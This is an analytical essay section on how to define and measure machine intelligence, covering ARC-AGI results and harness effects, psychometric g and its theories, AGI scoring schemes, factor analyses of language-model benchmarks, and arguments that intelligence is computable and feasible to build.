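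This gives Chollet an answer to people who complain about the "AI effect", the habit of no longer calling something intelligent once a machine can do it. He thinks the critics who do this are often right, because the intelligence lay in writing the program rather than in the program itself.

Chollet therefore defines a system's intelligence as its "skill-acquisition efficiency" over a range of tasks. The definition accounts for what the system knew at the start (its priors), how much it practised (its experience) and how different the new situations are from those it practised on.

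Suppose two people reach the same standard in Spanish, Ana after 300 hours of study and Ben after 400. If Ana already spoke Portuguese, and that was worth 200 hours of study, she needed the equivalent of 500 hours, so Ben learned more efficiently even though he studied for longer. A machine's head start is much harder to quantify.

Chollet's full definition measures these quantities by the lengths of programs, so nobody can compute it exactly either. It still needs a range of tasks. Chollet openly chooses human tasks because he wants to compare machines with people, and he doesn't claim to cover every possible environment.

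Skill gained from large numbers of training examples matters as much to the extinction argument as any other skill, just as high running costs don't make a capable machine harmless. Learning efficiency still matters because it is evidence of how a system will perform on unfamiliar tasks, for which developers have no examples to train it on. It therefore bears on the premise missing from step 3, that success on known tasks carries over to new ones.

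### The ARC-AGI tests

Chollet's paper introduced a test of this ability, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), whose first version is now called ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of grids of coloured squares. A hidden rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid.

In a typical puzzle, each example might pair a grid of green outlines on black with a copy in which every closed outline is filled with yellow. If the new grid has five outlines and two of them have gaps, the solver should fill only the other three. One wrong square makes the whole answer wrong. The puzzles draw only on knowledge that Chollet considers close to innate in people, such as a grasp of objects and simple counting, so knowing a lot of facts shouldn't help.

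ARC-AGI-2, released in 2025, has harder puzzles of the same kind. ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, consists of small games without instructions, in which players have to discover by experiment what their actions do and how to win. The score depends on whether a player finishes and on how many actions the player needs compared with people.

The table combines scores from *Results*, a list kept by ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests, with figures from Faisal's (2026) news report in *ARC Prize 2026*.

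| Model | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3, as listed | ARC-AGI-3, standard harness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 98.5% | 95.8% | 100% | 70.3% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 98.5% | 93.8% | 97.7% | 81.2% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | 98.5% | 91.3% | 97.5% | 49.8% |

A harness is the software that surrounds a model and controls things like what the model remembers between moves. Under ARC Prize's standard harness, a model keeps only the notes it writes. The alternative, the Provider Adapter, preserves the model's hidden reasoning and condenses long histories. GPT-6.2 Astra beats Claude Fable 5.2 in the listed scores but loses to it under the standard harness, so the ranking of real systems can reverse much as it did in the toy case.

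Scores on ARC-AGI-3 have risen quickly. In May 2026, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reported 0.43 per cent for GPT-5.5 and 0.18 per cent for Opus 4.7. By September, GPT-6 Astra had reached 62.7 per cent under the standard harness and 99.9 per cent with the Provider Adapter, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

Those two runs cost $26,098 and $18,817, and the cheaper one got the better result. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* plots cost against score on the grounds that intelligence includes solving problems with few resources. But the cost of human thinking depends heavily on what one counts. ARC Prize paid its human testers about $12.78 for each game they attempted, plus $5 for each one they completed. The energy their brains used would have cost about 0.067 cents a game as electricity. The attempt fee alone is about 19,000 times the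 electricity cost, and neither is obviously the right figure to compare with a computing bill.

Counting actions avoids this problem. ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public and calculated the median number of actions taken by those who completed each level. With the Provider Adapter, GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than this median on 96 per cent of levels, and about half as many on average. This is good evidence that the model can learn unfamiliar games efficiently, and it counts against the idea that such systems only repeat what they have memorised.

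The count starts when the game does, so it doesn't measure how efficient the system is in Chollet's full sense. It leaves out everything the model learned in training and everything the human players learned growing up. A fair comparison would need to put a value on both, and there is no agreed way to do that.

Built-in knowledge can let a much smaller program solve some puzzles very cheaply. In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger describe a program with no neural network that searches for short rules, guided by pattern-matchers for the kind of basic knowledge the puzzles assume. It solved 13.33 per cent of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles at $0.000035 per puzzle. According to ARC Prize, the best contest entry of 2025 scored 24 per cent on a private set at $0.20 per puzzle. By cost alone, the small program is thousands of times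 more efficient, but some of the credit belongs to the people who chose its pattern-matchers.

Contest entries raise the same issue. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system that scored 87.22 on ARC-AGI-2 and 75.56 on ARC-AGI-3 without internet access and on limited hardware. For ARC-AGI-3, the agents try short series of actions and record confirmed rules and rejected guesses in files. They don't train on the test games, so they learn each game as they play. Frieder attributes the scores to many complementary choices in design and training, so it is hard to say how much of the skill comes from the model and how much from its designer.

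ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. It does not call GPT-6 Astra AGI. ARC Prize's games have fixed rules and definite endings, unlike much of the real world. The foundation plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, and Faisal reports that it will test whether systems can produce original ideas.

### Whether one number is warranted

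Even a perfect test of learning would cover only some of what people mean by intelligence. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, the philosophers Kendra Chilson and Eric Schwitzgebel still treat intelligence as a capacity to achieve goals, but add that the system must do so by using information. They deny that a system has a single overall level of this capacity, because there are a great many possible goals and environments and no neutral way to sort them into types and weigh them.

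Someone could still try to give a system a single intelligence score, say 3.56, by listing kinds of task, giving each a weight and penalising serious weaknesses. Chilson and Schwitzgebel object that another model, about as plausible, would always give a very different number. For example, picking out objects in a cluttered room takes a lot of sophisticated processing, but it is far from clear that human vision belongs on the same scale as solving word puzzles. Leaving vision out would exclude a large part of human thinking, and including it means choosing a weight for it.

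Chilson and Schwitzgebel call AI "strange intelligence" because it combines superhuman and subhuman abilities in patterns that people don't expect. An image classifier may do well on thousands of photographs and then mistake a strawberry for a toy poodle. People also make strange mistakes, such as falling for optical illusions, and nobody concludes from this that they lack general intelligence. If Chilson and Schwitzgebel are right, we can't infer much about an AI system's general intelligence from one ridiculous error or one excellent score.

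This problem arises in practice with GPT-6 Astra. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that, under the same standard harness, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent on ARC-AGI-3, about eight times the 7.8 per cent scored by its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. But both models scored 61 on a broader index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis.

An average can also hide an important weakness. Suppose a project has three stages and fails if any stage fails. One system has success rates of 90, 90 and 10 per cent, and another has 60 per cent at every stage. The first has the higher average, 63 per cent against 60. But if the stages are independent, it completes the project only 8 per cent of the time, while the second does so about 22 per cent of the time. Anyone estimating what a machine could do in the world therefore needs to know how success on a project depends on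 success at its separate tasks.

Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, go further and deny that people are general at all. They argue that people are good at the things that mattered for their survival and can't see how much lies outside that range. Magnus Carlsen, perhaps the best human chess player ever, is poor at chess by the standard of ordinary chess programs, and people think he is good only because they compare him with other people.

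Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, objected that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. In their view, a brain is general because it could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that no brain has unlimited time or memory, and that people can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

Both sides have a point, by different standards. People can do only a narrow range of all possible tasks, but a much broader range than beavers or Stockfish can. Only the second comparison matters to the extinction argument, because machines would compete with people over things that people do or care about, not over problems that will never arise.

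Goldfeder and colleagues also dismiss Legg and Hutter's definition as infeasible, since no system with finite resources could be good at everything computable. That seems hasty, because Legg and Hutter offer a scale on which any agent gets some score, even if it is good at only some things. They also put most of the weight on simple environments, so an agent with limited resources wouldn't have to divide them equally among infinitely many tasks.

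Goldfeder and colleagues instead prefer "superhuman adaptable intelligence", which they measure by how quickly a system learns new tasks. The system must be able to surpass people at anything they can do and also learn useful tasks that people can't do. This definition still depends on which tasks count as useful, which Goldfeder and colleagues leave open.

The case against a single scale doesn't rule out superintelligence. An AI that far exceeded the best humans on nearly every task would be ahead under almost any reasonable weighting, so we could call it superintelligent without a single scale. The case is a stronger objection to claims about a system that is ahead on some tasks and behind on others, such as the claim that it is "80 per cent of the way" to human intelligence. Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect machines to keep some weaknesses as long as their design differs from ours. They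 may be right, but a machine could be dangerous without being better than people at everything.

A single number is reasonable when someone has a specific purpose and states the tasks and weights. For example, a company that wants to automate its customer service can weight each kind of enquiry by how often it comes up. For extinction risk, a profile is more informative, because it could compare machines with people separately on abilities such as AI research, hacking, persuasion and long-term planning.

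The calculator and Stockfish would both do badly on Legg and Hutter's formula, for the same reason as Deep Blue. Neither can learn a new kind of task, so both would score zero on ARC-AGI-3. The language-model agent can clearly handle a wider range of tasks than either. The best such agents also match people at learning small, unfamiliar games, at least with a suitable harness, but that result isn't enough to assign them a single level of intelligence.

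### How a bad choice of tasks shows itself

A poorly chosen test of intelligence is easiest to spot when it produces an absurd ranking. Legg and Hutter note that if survival or number of offspring were the test of an animal's intelligence, bacteria might be the most intelligent life on Earth.

A reasonable task can still underestimate ability if it is presented badly. Rats learn some relationships much more easily by smell than through their other senses, so a researcher who used only lights would underestimate them. OpenAI made a similar complaint about ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games on which GPT-5.6 Sol did badly even though it had solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a longstanding open problem in mathematics. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the scores tripled when the company let the model keep its reasoning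 and condense its history. In one game, no leading model had got past the first level under the official harness, but GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six levels with the new settings.

ARC Prize keeps the standard harness because it gives every company's model the same conditions, and because it believes a future AGI should be able to succeed under them. The standard harness is necessary for comparing models, but the best complete system is a better guide to what AI could do to the world, because people will use models with whatever software makes them most effective.

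A test can also become so easy that systems of different ability get the same score. Ten entries on ARC Prize's list scored exactly 98.5 per cent on the older ARC-AGI-1. One of them, Gemini 3.8 Flash, scored only 35 per cent on ARC-AGI-3, while others scored almost 100.

The opposite problem arises when a system improves on the test but not on other tasks. Chollet observes that winning programs in machine learning contests are often too specialised to use on the real problem behind the contest. Testers can check for this by trying a system on tasks its developers haven't seen. They can also recalculate the ranking under several reasonable sets of weights. The choice of weights hardly matters if the order stays the same, but otherwise it largely determines the ranking.

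People on either side of the argument can also pick tasks to suit their conclusion. A sceptic who always chooses tasks that machines currently fail will never have to concede, and an enthusiast who counts only tasks that machines have mastered will always conclude that machines are catching up with people. Both could avoid this by fixing the tasks, the weights and the passing score before they see the results.

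## Comparing the measure with psychology

Psychologists have measured intelligence for more than a century without agreeing on a definition. They give many different tests to a large group of people and use patterns in the scores to help decide how much weight each test deserves. But the result describes how people differ, whereas the task definition is about what a single system can do.

### Spearman's general factor

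In 1904 the English psychologist Charles Spearman reported that people who did well on one kind of mental test tended to do well on others. Psychologists measure the strength of this link as a correlation, which is 0 when two sets of scores have no linear relationship and 1 when they rise and fall exactly together. The GreaterWrong page *General intelligence* gives a correlation of 0.67 between students' scores in French and English, and says the English scores therefore predict 67 per cent of the variation in the French ones. This is a common mistake. The share of variation predicted is the square of the correlation, which here is about 45 per cent (0.67 × 0.67).

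Suppose the French marks have a standard deviation (roughly, the typical distance from the average) of 10 points. Someone who guesses the average for every student will typically be about 10 points out. Someone who also knows the English marks, and makes the best use of them, will typically be about 7.4 points out. The variance of the errors (the square of their standard deviation) falls from 100 to 55.

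Scores on almost all mental tests correlate positively with one another. *Defining Intelligence*, by Gilles Gignac and Eva Szodorai, puts the average correlation at about 0.45 to 0.50. Spearman explained the pattern by supposing that every score reflects a general factor, g, plus something specific to the test. Factor analysis, the statistical method that grew out of this idea, estimates each test's loading, which is how strongly the test correlates with g.

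If g is the only thing that links the tests, the correlation between any two equals the product of their loadings. Suppose vocabulary and puzzles correlate at 0.72, vocabulary and arithmetic at 0.63, and puzzles and arithmetic at 0.56. Multiplying the first two figures and dividing by the third cancels the loadings for puzzles and arithmetic, leaving the square of the loading for vocabulary. The result is 0.81, so the loading for vocabulary is 0.9. The loading for puzzles is then 0.72 ÷ 0.9 = 0.8, and the loading for arithmetic is 0.63 ÷ 0.9 = 0.7. The square of each loading is the share of that test's variance that g accounts for, which is 81, 64 and 49 per cent respectively, or about 65 per cent on average.

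Three tests produce only three correlations, all of which are needed to estimate the three loadings, so none are left to check whether a single factor fits. Twelve tests produce 66 correlations but only 12 loadings, so a single factor may fit badly, and the misfit can point to further factors. In real sets of tests given to people, g typically accounts for 35 to 50 per cent of the variance.

### Why g is not an amount of ability

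Suppose a new teaching method adds 20 points to every pupil's score on every test. Everyone can now solve more problems, but the correlations between tests stay the same, and so does g's share of the variance. Or imagine a population of a million identical copies of one brilliant engineer. Their scores never differ, so a psychologist testing them would find no g, although each copy can solve as many problems as the original.

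Arthur Jensen, one of the best-known defenders of g, thought it was a misunderstanding to call g a psychological process. Hermann Ebbinghaus discovered basic facts about memory in the nineteenth century by testing only himself, but nobody could discover g by studying one person. Finding g in a group also doesn't show that its members are especially clever, since researchers have found it in dogs, deer and orangutans.

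A person's score on g still shows where they stand among the people who took the tests, and it helps to predict their success at school, performance at work and lifespan. But the scale has no natural zero or unit, so an IQ of 140 doesn't mean twice as much intelligence as an IQ of 70.

GreaterWrong compares AI researchers who rely on g to an inventor who wants to build the first aeroplane and starts by studying why some pigeons fly better than others. The inventor should ask how birds stay up at all, and AI researchers should likewise ask what lets humans learn so many more things than chimpanzees can. The answer may well lie in abilities that nearly all people share. Factor analysis can't detect those in a human population, because if everyone gets full marks on a test, the scores can't correlate with anything.

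### The hierarchy of abilities

Louis Thurstone argued in 1938 that intelligence consists of seven primary abilities, including verbal fluency and spatial visualisation. Pothos and Widdows explain in *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences* (2025) that this view is compatible with Spearman's if specific abilities sit below a general one, although it looked like a rejection. Raymond Cattell distinguished fluid ability, which people use on problems that need little prior knowledge, from crystallised ability, which depends on what they have learned. Fluid ability declines with age while crystallised ability grows.

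The Cattell-Horn-Carroll model, probably the most widely used, combines these ideas in three levels. The bottom level contains dozens of narrow abilities, such as reading comprehension or working out a rule from examples. The middle level groups those that correlate especially strongly into about 17 broad abilities, including fluid reasoning, visual processing, working memory and processing speed. The top level is g. The broad abilities typically correlate with one another at about 0.60 to 0.65, but some psychologists who use the model prefer to leave g out and report only those correlations.

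Many versions of the task definition emphasize breadth, and the hierarchy supports this, because even psychologists who believe in g need a wide range of tests to measure it. The hierarchy fits less well with the idea of a single gap between machines and people, because even two people with the same overall score can have quite different strengths and weaknesses.

### Explaining g without a single cause

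Spearman thought of g as a kind of mental energy, and later writers have suggested that it is the speed or efficiency of the brain. But tests can correlate without any such common cause, as the psychologist Godfrey Thomson argued in 1916. If the mind had 20 small, unrelated processes and each test drew on ten of them at random, two tests would share five processes on average. If all the processes mattered equally, the scores would correlate at about 0.5, which is close to what psychologists find, even though nobody in this imaginary population would have a general ability.

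Two newer theories also explain the correlations between test scores without a single common cause. According to mutualism, abilities help each other grow. A large vocabulary helps a child follow a maths lesson, and good reasoning helps a child guess the meanings of new words. Process overlap theory, which is closer to Thomson's idea, holds that different tests draw on overlapping sets of processes, and that almost all tests need some of these, such as attention control. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) distinguishes "psychometric g", a statistical summary of test scores, from "psychological g", a real capacity that causes the correlations. All three theories accept psychometric g, at least in a limited form, but deny psychological g.

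The evidence doesn't clearly favour one explanation. Most adults can repeat about seven digits after hearing them once. After some 250 hours of practice, two college students could repeat 68 and 82, but other research found that training people on digits didn't help them remember letters. This counts against a simple version of mutualism, in which a gain in one ability should spread to others, though its defenders could reply that the students had learned a trick rather than improved their memories. In another study, 101 people took nine tests on 100 occasions. Some of a person's abilities tended to rise and fall together from one occasion to the next, which Gignac and Szodorai take as a sign of a shared foundation, but differences in how well the person had slept could have the same effect.

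The task definition doesn't mention causes, so it is neutral between these theories. But the theories matter to the premise missing from step 3, that success on known tasks carries over to unfamiliar ones. If g has a single cause, a machine with plenty of it should do well on almost any task. Thomson's theory also gives the premise some support. Suppose a machine lacks one of the 20 processes and fails every task that needs it. A random task has a one in two chance of needing that process, so the machine would pass ten random tasks in a row only about once in a thousand times. But people don't choose test questions at random, and if none of the questions needs a certain process, adding more like them won't show that the machine lacks it.

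### Broader accounts of intelligence

Some psychologists think ordinary intelligence tests cover too little. Robert Sternberg distinguishes analytical intelligence from creative intelligence, for dealing with new situations, and practical intelligence, for adapting to one's surroundings. Howard Gardner proposes a longer list of separate intelligences, including linguistic, spatial, musical and interpersonal.

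The main evidence against Gardner is that several of these supposedly separate intelligences correlate. People with stronger verbal abilities tend to have stronger spatial abilities, and people with higher general test scores tend to be better at processing faces, which is part of understanding other people. The evidence against Sternberg's practical intelligence is that conventional tests predict job performance fairly well, which they shouldn't if practical success depended mainly on an ability they miss. Neither finding shows that the tests capture every ability, and someone can have perfect pitch with an average IQ, for example.

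Under the task definition, this is mostly a dispute about which tasks to count. The difficulty of calming an angry customer lies in working out what to do, so the definition counts it as an intellectual task and already includes much of what Sternberg and Gardner thought the tests left out. Their accounts are more of a problem for anyone who infers general ability from written exams alone.

### Intelligence or achievement

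Gignac and Szodorai's own definition, in *Defining Intelligence*, is harder to reconcile with the argument. They define human intelligence as the maximal capacity to achieve a novel goal using perceptual-cognitive processes, which include attention and vision. For machines, they replace these processes with computational algorithms. They distinguish intelligence from achievement, which is success at a task someone has studied or practised for, and from expertise, which is exceptional skill gained through long practice. Gignac and Szodorai concluded in 2024 that AI had shown achievement and perhaps expertise, but that the evidence for artificial intelligence in their sense was much weaker.

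Practice can raise people's scores on intelligence tests. When people took a hard version of Raven's matrices three times, about 45 days apart, they got about two more of the 36 questions right with each retake. Later studies suggested that the gains came from familiarity with the format and better strategies, not from better reasoning. AI developers went much further and trained programs on large numbers of similar puzzles, which in human testing would count as seeing the exam in advance.

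A defender of the task definition can reply that results are just as real when they come from training. A surgeon who has removed 2,000 appendixes relies on expertise, and the patient benefits from it. Most paid work is fairly familiar to the people who do it, so machines could take over much of it with learned skill alone.

This reply works for routine tasks, but the extinction argument also depends on machines being able to do AI research and cope with people who are trying to stop them, and both tasks keep producing new problems.

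The distinction between intelligence and achievement matters most when a model's training data includes the test questions, a problem testers call contamination. Suppose a model has trained on 40 of a test's 100 questions, with their answers. If it gets all 40 right and half of the other 60, it scores 70, although its success rate on new questions is only 50 per cent. Developers can also raise scores without contamination, because they know which tests people will use to judge their models. Krakauer points out that human testing has no such feedback loop.

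Newer tests have made this objection harder to defend. In September 2026, after the release of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI president Greg Brockman and Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, both said that AGI had arrived, or that they thought it had. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) criticizes both for giving no definition or test, and looks for evidence in Astra's results on the ARC-AGI-3 games. Astra did well on these games, which come close to what Gignac and Szodorai mean by a novel goal because players get no instructions. But Gignac and Szodorai also want every test-taker to face the same conditions, and Astra's score depended heavily on the harness.

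Unsolved problems are even better protected against leaks. GPT-5.6 Sol can't have copied its solution to the cycle double cover conjecture, because nobody had one. The model had learned a great deal of mathematics beforehand, but human mathematicians also study for years before they prove anything new, and hardly anyone concludes that their proofs show expertise rather than intelligence. Results like these seem to rebut the claim that AI only shows achievement, at least in the fields where it has produced them.

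### Scoring a machine like a person

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) uses the psychologists' hierarchy to measure how close a machine is to a human level. It defines AGI as an AI system with at least the range and level of mental skill of a well-educated adult. The paper's many co-authors include Kevin McGrew, who helped to develop the Cattell-Horn-Carroll model, and Gabriel Alfour, who co-wrote The Compendium. The measure covers ten areas of ability, each weighted at 10 per cent, and adapts tests that psychologists use on people.

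| Area (maximum 10% each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning about new problems | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Storing new long-term memories | 0% | 0% |
| Retrieving memories without making things up | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
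| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

The rise in on-the-spot reasoning is striking because this area tests novelty most directly. Both models scored zero for storing new memories, that is, for learning something from recent experience and keeping it.

A total can hide a gap like that. A system with full marks in nine areas and zero in the tenth scores 90 per cent, the same as one that scores 90 per cent in every area. A system that scored zero for hearing could still be an excellent accountant, but one that scored zero for long-term memory would not remember what it had agreed with its clients the day before. Henry Molaison, an American, had a similar gap after brain surgery in 1953 left him unable to form new lasting memories. He still scored above average on IQ tests, but he needed other people to look after him for the rest of his life.

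Written notes can make up for some of this, and AI agents now use them routinely. Hendrycks and colleagues wanted to test the underlying abilities separately because a system may work around a missing one on ordinary tasks. That makes sense for comparing a machine with a human mind, but if the aim is to predict what the machine can do, a workaround that succeeds is as good as the ability itself, and how often the workaround fails matters most.

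In August 2026 Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only these two models on the project's website, so the agents of 2026 have no official score. *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025) argues that ordinary research and engineering will supply most of what is missing. In it, Adam Khoja, who also worked on the definition, gives a 50 per cent chance of a score of at least 95 per cent by the end of 2028, and an 80 per cent chance by the end of 2030. The blog essay *Continual Learning* objects that nobody can extend a trend that has stayed at zero. That is a good reason to distrust a precise date, but not to expect a long wait, since on-the-spot reasoning also stood at zero in 2023.

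A score of 100 per cent would not answer The Compendium's question, because Hendrycks and colleagues leave out specialised professional skills and say that they are not directly predicting automation. A machine could pass every test and still know too little to run a company. Another could automate thousands of jobs despite failing the questions on rhythm.

On this scale, the pocket calculator would get a few marks for arithmetic and speed, and Stockfish would get almost none. Stockfish wins from chess positions that nobody has seen before, but its developers built it to do that, so Gignac and Szodorai would probably count this as achievement rather than intelligence. The language-model agent does much better by both standards. Its abilities are broad, with some deep gaps, and the best agents have solved problems that were new to everyone.

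### General factors in AI test results

Several researchers have run factor analyses on AI systems, treating each model like a person taking a set of tests. Ilić and Gignac's *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2023) analysed 591 language models and found an average correlation of 0.73 between 12 tests, well above the human figure. An earlier analysis, Burnell and colleagues' *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023), found three factors in a much smaller sample, and its statistical model fitted the data poorly. Two papers from 2026, *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* and Hardy, Reuel and colleagues' *AI Cartography*, again found a general factor.

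| Study | Models | Tests | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* | 29 | 27 | Three factors, with 33%, 31% and 17% of the variance |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | General factor with 66% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | General factor with 75% |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | General factor with 90% |
| Hardy and colleagues | over 4,000 | 6 | General factor plus a separate factor for each test |

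These percentages are not strictly comparable. Krakauer used principal component analysis, which is related to factor analysis but tends to give higher figures. If five tests all correlate with one another at 0.5, the first principal component accounts for 60 per cent of the variance, while g accounts for 50 per cent in a factor analysis.

The larger general factor in language models' scores does not show that they have more general intelligence than people, because it could have quite different causes. One is that newer models are better at everything. Suppose two old models score 10 and 20 on a maths test, and 20 and 10 on a reading test. Two new models score 80 and 90 on maths, and 90 and 80 on reading. Within each generation, the model that is better at maths is worse at reading. Yet across all four models, the two tests correlate at 0.96. When Krakauer removed the effect of release dates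 from the real scores, the general factor's share fell from 90 to 77 per cent, so progress over time explains part of the factor but apparently not most of it.

Model size also plays a part. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) reports that comprehension, one of the three factors in the 2023 study, correlated at 0.70 with the logarithm of the number of a model's parameters (its adjustable numbers). Different companies also train their models on much of the same text from the internet.

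Many models in public rankings are existing models that hobbyists or companies have adjusted slightly and submitted under a new name, so counting them separately is a bit like testing one person many times under different names. Ilić and Gignac started with 3,862 models and removed 85 per cent of them for this and other reasons, though they got similar results with larger samples. Hardy and colleagues found that information about who had submitted a model explained about 9 per cent of the variation in scores that affects rankings, more than the model's basic design did.

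The choice of tests matters too. None of Ilić and Gignac's 12 tests measured spatial ability, short-term memory or speed, so they wrote of "general ability" rather than "artificial general intelligence". Their tests were also very long, which makes scores more reliable and correlations higher. On the six tests with 52 questions or fewer, the average correlation was 0.63.

The factor may also be changing as developers build different kinds of model. On four tests, Krakauer found that it explained 92 per cent of the variance among models from 2023 and early 2024, but 64 per cent among those released from September 2024 onwards, when models that reason at length before answering began to appear. The last group contained only four models, so this is weak evidence that models are becoming more specialised.

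Gignac and Szodorai proposed using the term AGI for such a factor, by analogy with g in people. By that definition, AGI already existed among the weak models of 2023, much as g exists among dogs, and its existence would not show whether machines could outwit anyone. The studies are more useful as evidence about step 3, because they show that a model which beats others on some tests will probably beat them on similar ones. But this predicts only how models rank against each other, and all of them, including the best, may still fail at a particular task.

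## Testing the claim that intelligence is mechanistic

Step 2 of the argument is the mechanistic claim, that intelligence results from ordinary physical processes that a machine could also carry out. The word "mechanistic" can refer to three different claims, and the argument depends on one of the two that are harder to defend. Many people accept step 2 immediately because the alternative sounds like magic.

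### Three claims in one word

The **physical claim** is that thinking has only physical causes. When someone solves a crossword clue, the answer comes entirely from cells, chemicals and electrical signals that obey the same laws as everything else.

The **computability claim** is that some computer program could reproduce what thinking achieves. This is a stronger claim than that intelligence is mechanistic, because a physical process might follow laws that no program can compute. Nobody has found such a process, but the idea of a physical law doesn't rule one out.

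The **feasibility claim** is that people can find such a program with the data, computing power and time they have. Encryption shows why this is much stronger than the claim that one exists. If someone locks a file with a 128-bit key, a short program that unlocks it certainly exists, since a program can contain the key. But there are 2¹²⁸ possible keys, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸, and a computer that tried a trillion per second would need about 10¹⁹ years to try them all, while the universe is about 1.4 × 10¹⁰ years old.

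The argument about automation needs the feasibility claim, because a program can't automate work unless someone can find it. The argument could hold without the physical claim, because the task definition requires only results. Even if people had immaterial souls, a machine might still get the same results by other means, as a calculator does with 17 × 23.

### The Dartmouth conjecture and the Church-Turing thesis

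John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky, Nathaniel Rochester and Claude Shannon gave artificial intelligence its name in a 1955 proposal for a summer workshop at Dartmouth College. They started from the conjecture that people could in principle describe every feature of intelligence so precisely that a machine could simulate it. They offered this version of the computability claim as a working assumption. They also thought that ten people could make a significant advance in two months on problems such as getting machines to use language. This forecast about feasibility was far too optimistic.

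Building AI has turned out not to require precise descriptions of how to do each task. Nobody can write down exactly how to recognise a friend's face, but developers can train a neural network (a program with many adjustable numbers) to do it from labelled photographs, without knowing beforehand which features it will use.

People often support the computability claim with the Church-Turing thesis, which Alonzo Church and Alan Turing reached separately in 1936. According to this thesis, a simple idealised computer, now called a Turing machine, can do any calculation that a person could do by following fixed rules with pencil and paper. Turing also showed that one such machine can do the work of any other if it has the right program. So if thinking consists of following such rules, an ordinary computer could do it, given enough memory and time.

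The Church-Turing thesis concerns rote procedures, and a brain might do something else. To apply the thesis to brains, we need another premise, that a computer can simulate any physical process as accurately as we like. Physics so far supports this premise well, since engineers simulate everything from bridges to chemical reactions. But the premise is a claim about nature that a future discovery could overturn, so the thesis is not a theorem about the brain, though people sometimes cite it as one.

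### Chalmers's two arguments

In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) gave two arguments that people will build AI at or above the human level. The first has three premises, which the reference page *Emulation argument for human-level AI* sets out.

1. The human brain is a machine.
2. People will be able to emulate that machine before long.
3. An emulation of it would be an AI.

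Chalmers concludes that there will be AI within centuries unless something prevents it, such as a war or a decision to stop.

The first premise is close to the physical claim, because Chalmers counts as a machine any system of parts that interact according to laws. The third is hard to deny if people judge AI by what it does, although the philosophers John Searle and Ned Block doubted that such a system would have a mind. The argument depends most on the second premise, since it includes both the computability claim and the feasibility claim. If the brain relied on a physical process that no program can reproduce, Chalmers would reply that engineers could build a machine that uses the same process. This reply would preserve the conclusion, but not the claim that an ordinary computer is enough.

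The second argument is that because evolution produced human-level intelligence, people can do it before long. This supports the feasibility claim more directly because it doesn't require anyone to copy a brain. Engineers can also plan ahead, which evolution can't do, and borrow ideas from each other.

But evolution took hundreds of millions of years and acted on a planet full of animals. We also can't tell from our own existence how likely it was to produce intelligence. Suppose intelligence evolves on one suitable planet in 10²⁰, and there are 10²² such planets. About 100 of them would have intelligent inhabitants, all of whom would observe that evolution had produced intelligence on their planet, even though it almost never does.

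Guerzhoy (2026), in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, uses evolution to argue against people who accept the physical claim but think that producing human-level language is intractable, meaning that the work grows impossibly fast as the problem gets bigger. If a physical process on Earth did it anyway, either something extremely unlikely happened or computer scientists are wrong about which problems are hard. Most of them believe, without proof, that P ≠ NP, which means that some problems are hard to solve even though their solutions are easy to check. Guerzhoy finds it easier to doubt the computer scientists' assumption than to believe in the unlikely event. But intractability concerns how the work grows with the size of the problem, so a third possibility is that a single problem of fixed size may merely take a very large amount of computation, which evolution may have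 done even if no company could.

### How much of a brain people can copy

Progress on Chalmers's second premise is fairly easy to check. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, distinguish a simulation, which matches a system's outputs, from an emulation, which also reproduces the internal causes of those outputs. A language model trained on someone's diary is a simulation of that person. It may imitate their style very well, but if asked about a childhood memory that isn't in the diary, it will probably make one up. An emulation would retrieve the memory or report that there wasn't one.

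The table shows how far researchers had got by September 2025, with approximate neuron counts.

| Animal | Neurons | Map of the wiring | Computer models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm (*C. elegans*) | 302 | Complete, for about ten worms | Reproduce some basic behaviours |
| Larval zebrafish | 100,000 | Images of the whole brain, with tracing under way | Reproduce some eye and swimming responses |
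| Fruit fly | 140,000 | Complete | Predict activity in circuits for feeding and grooming |
| Mouse | 70 million | One cubic millimetre, about 0.2% of the brain | Detailed models of small pieces of cortex |
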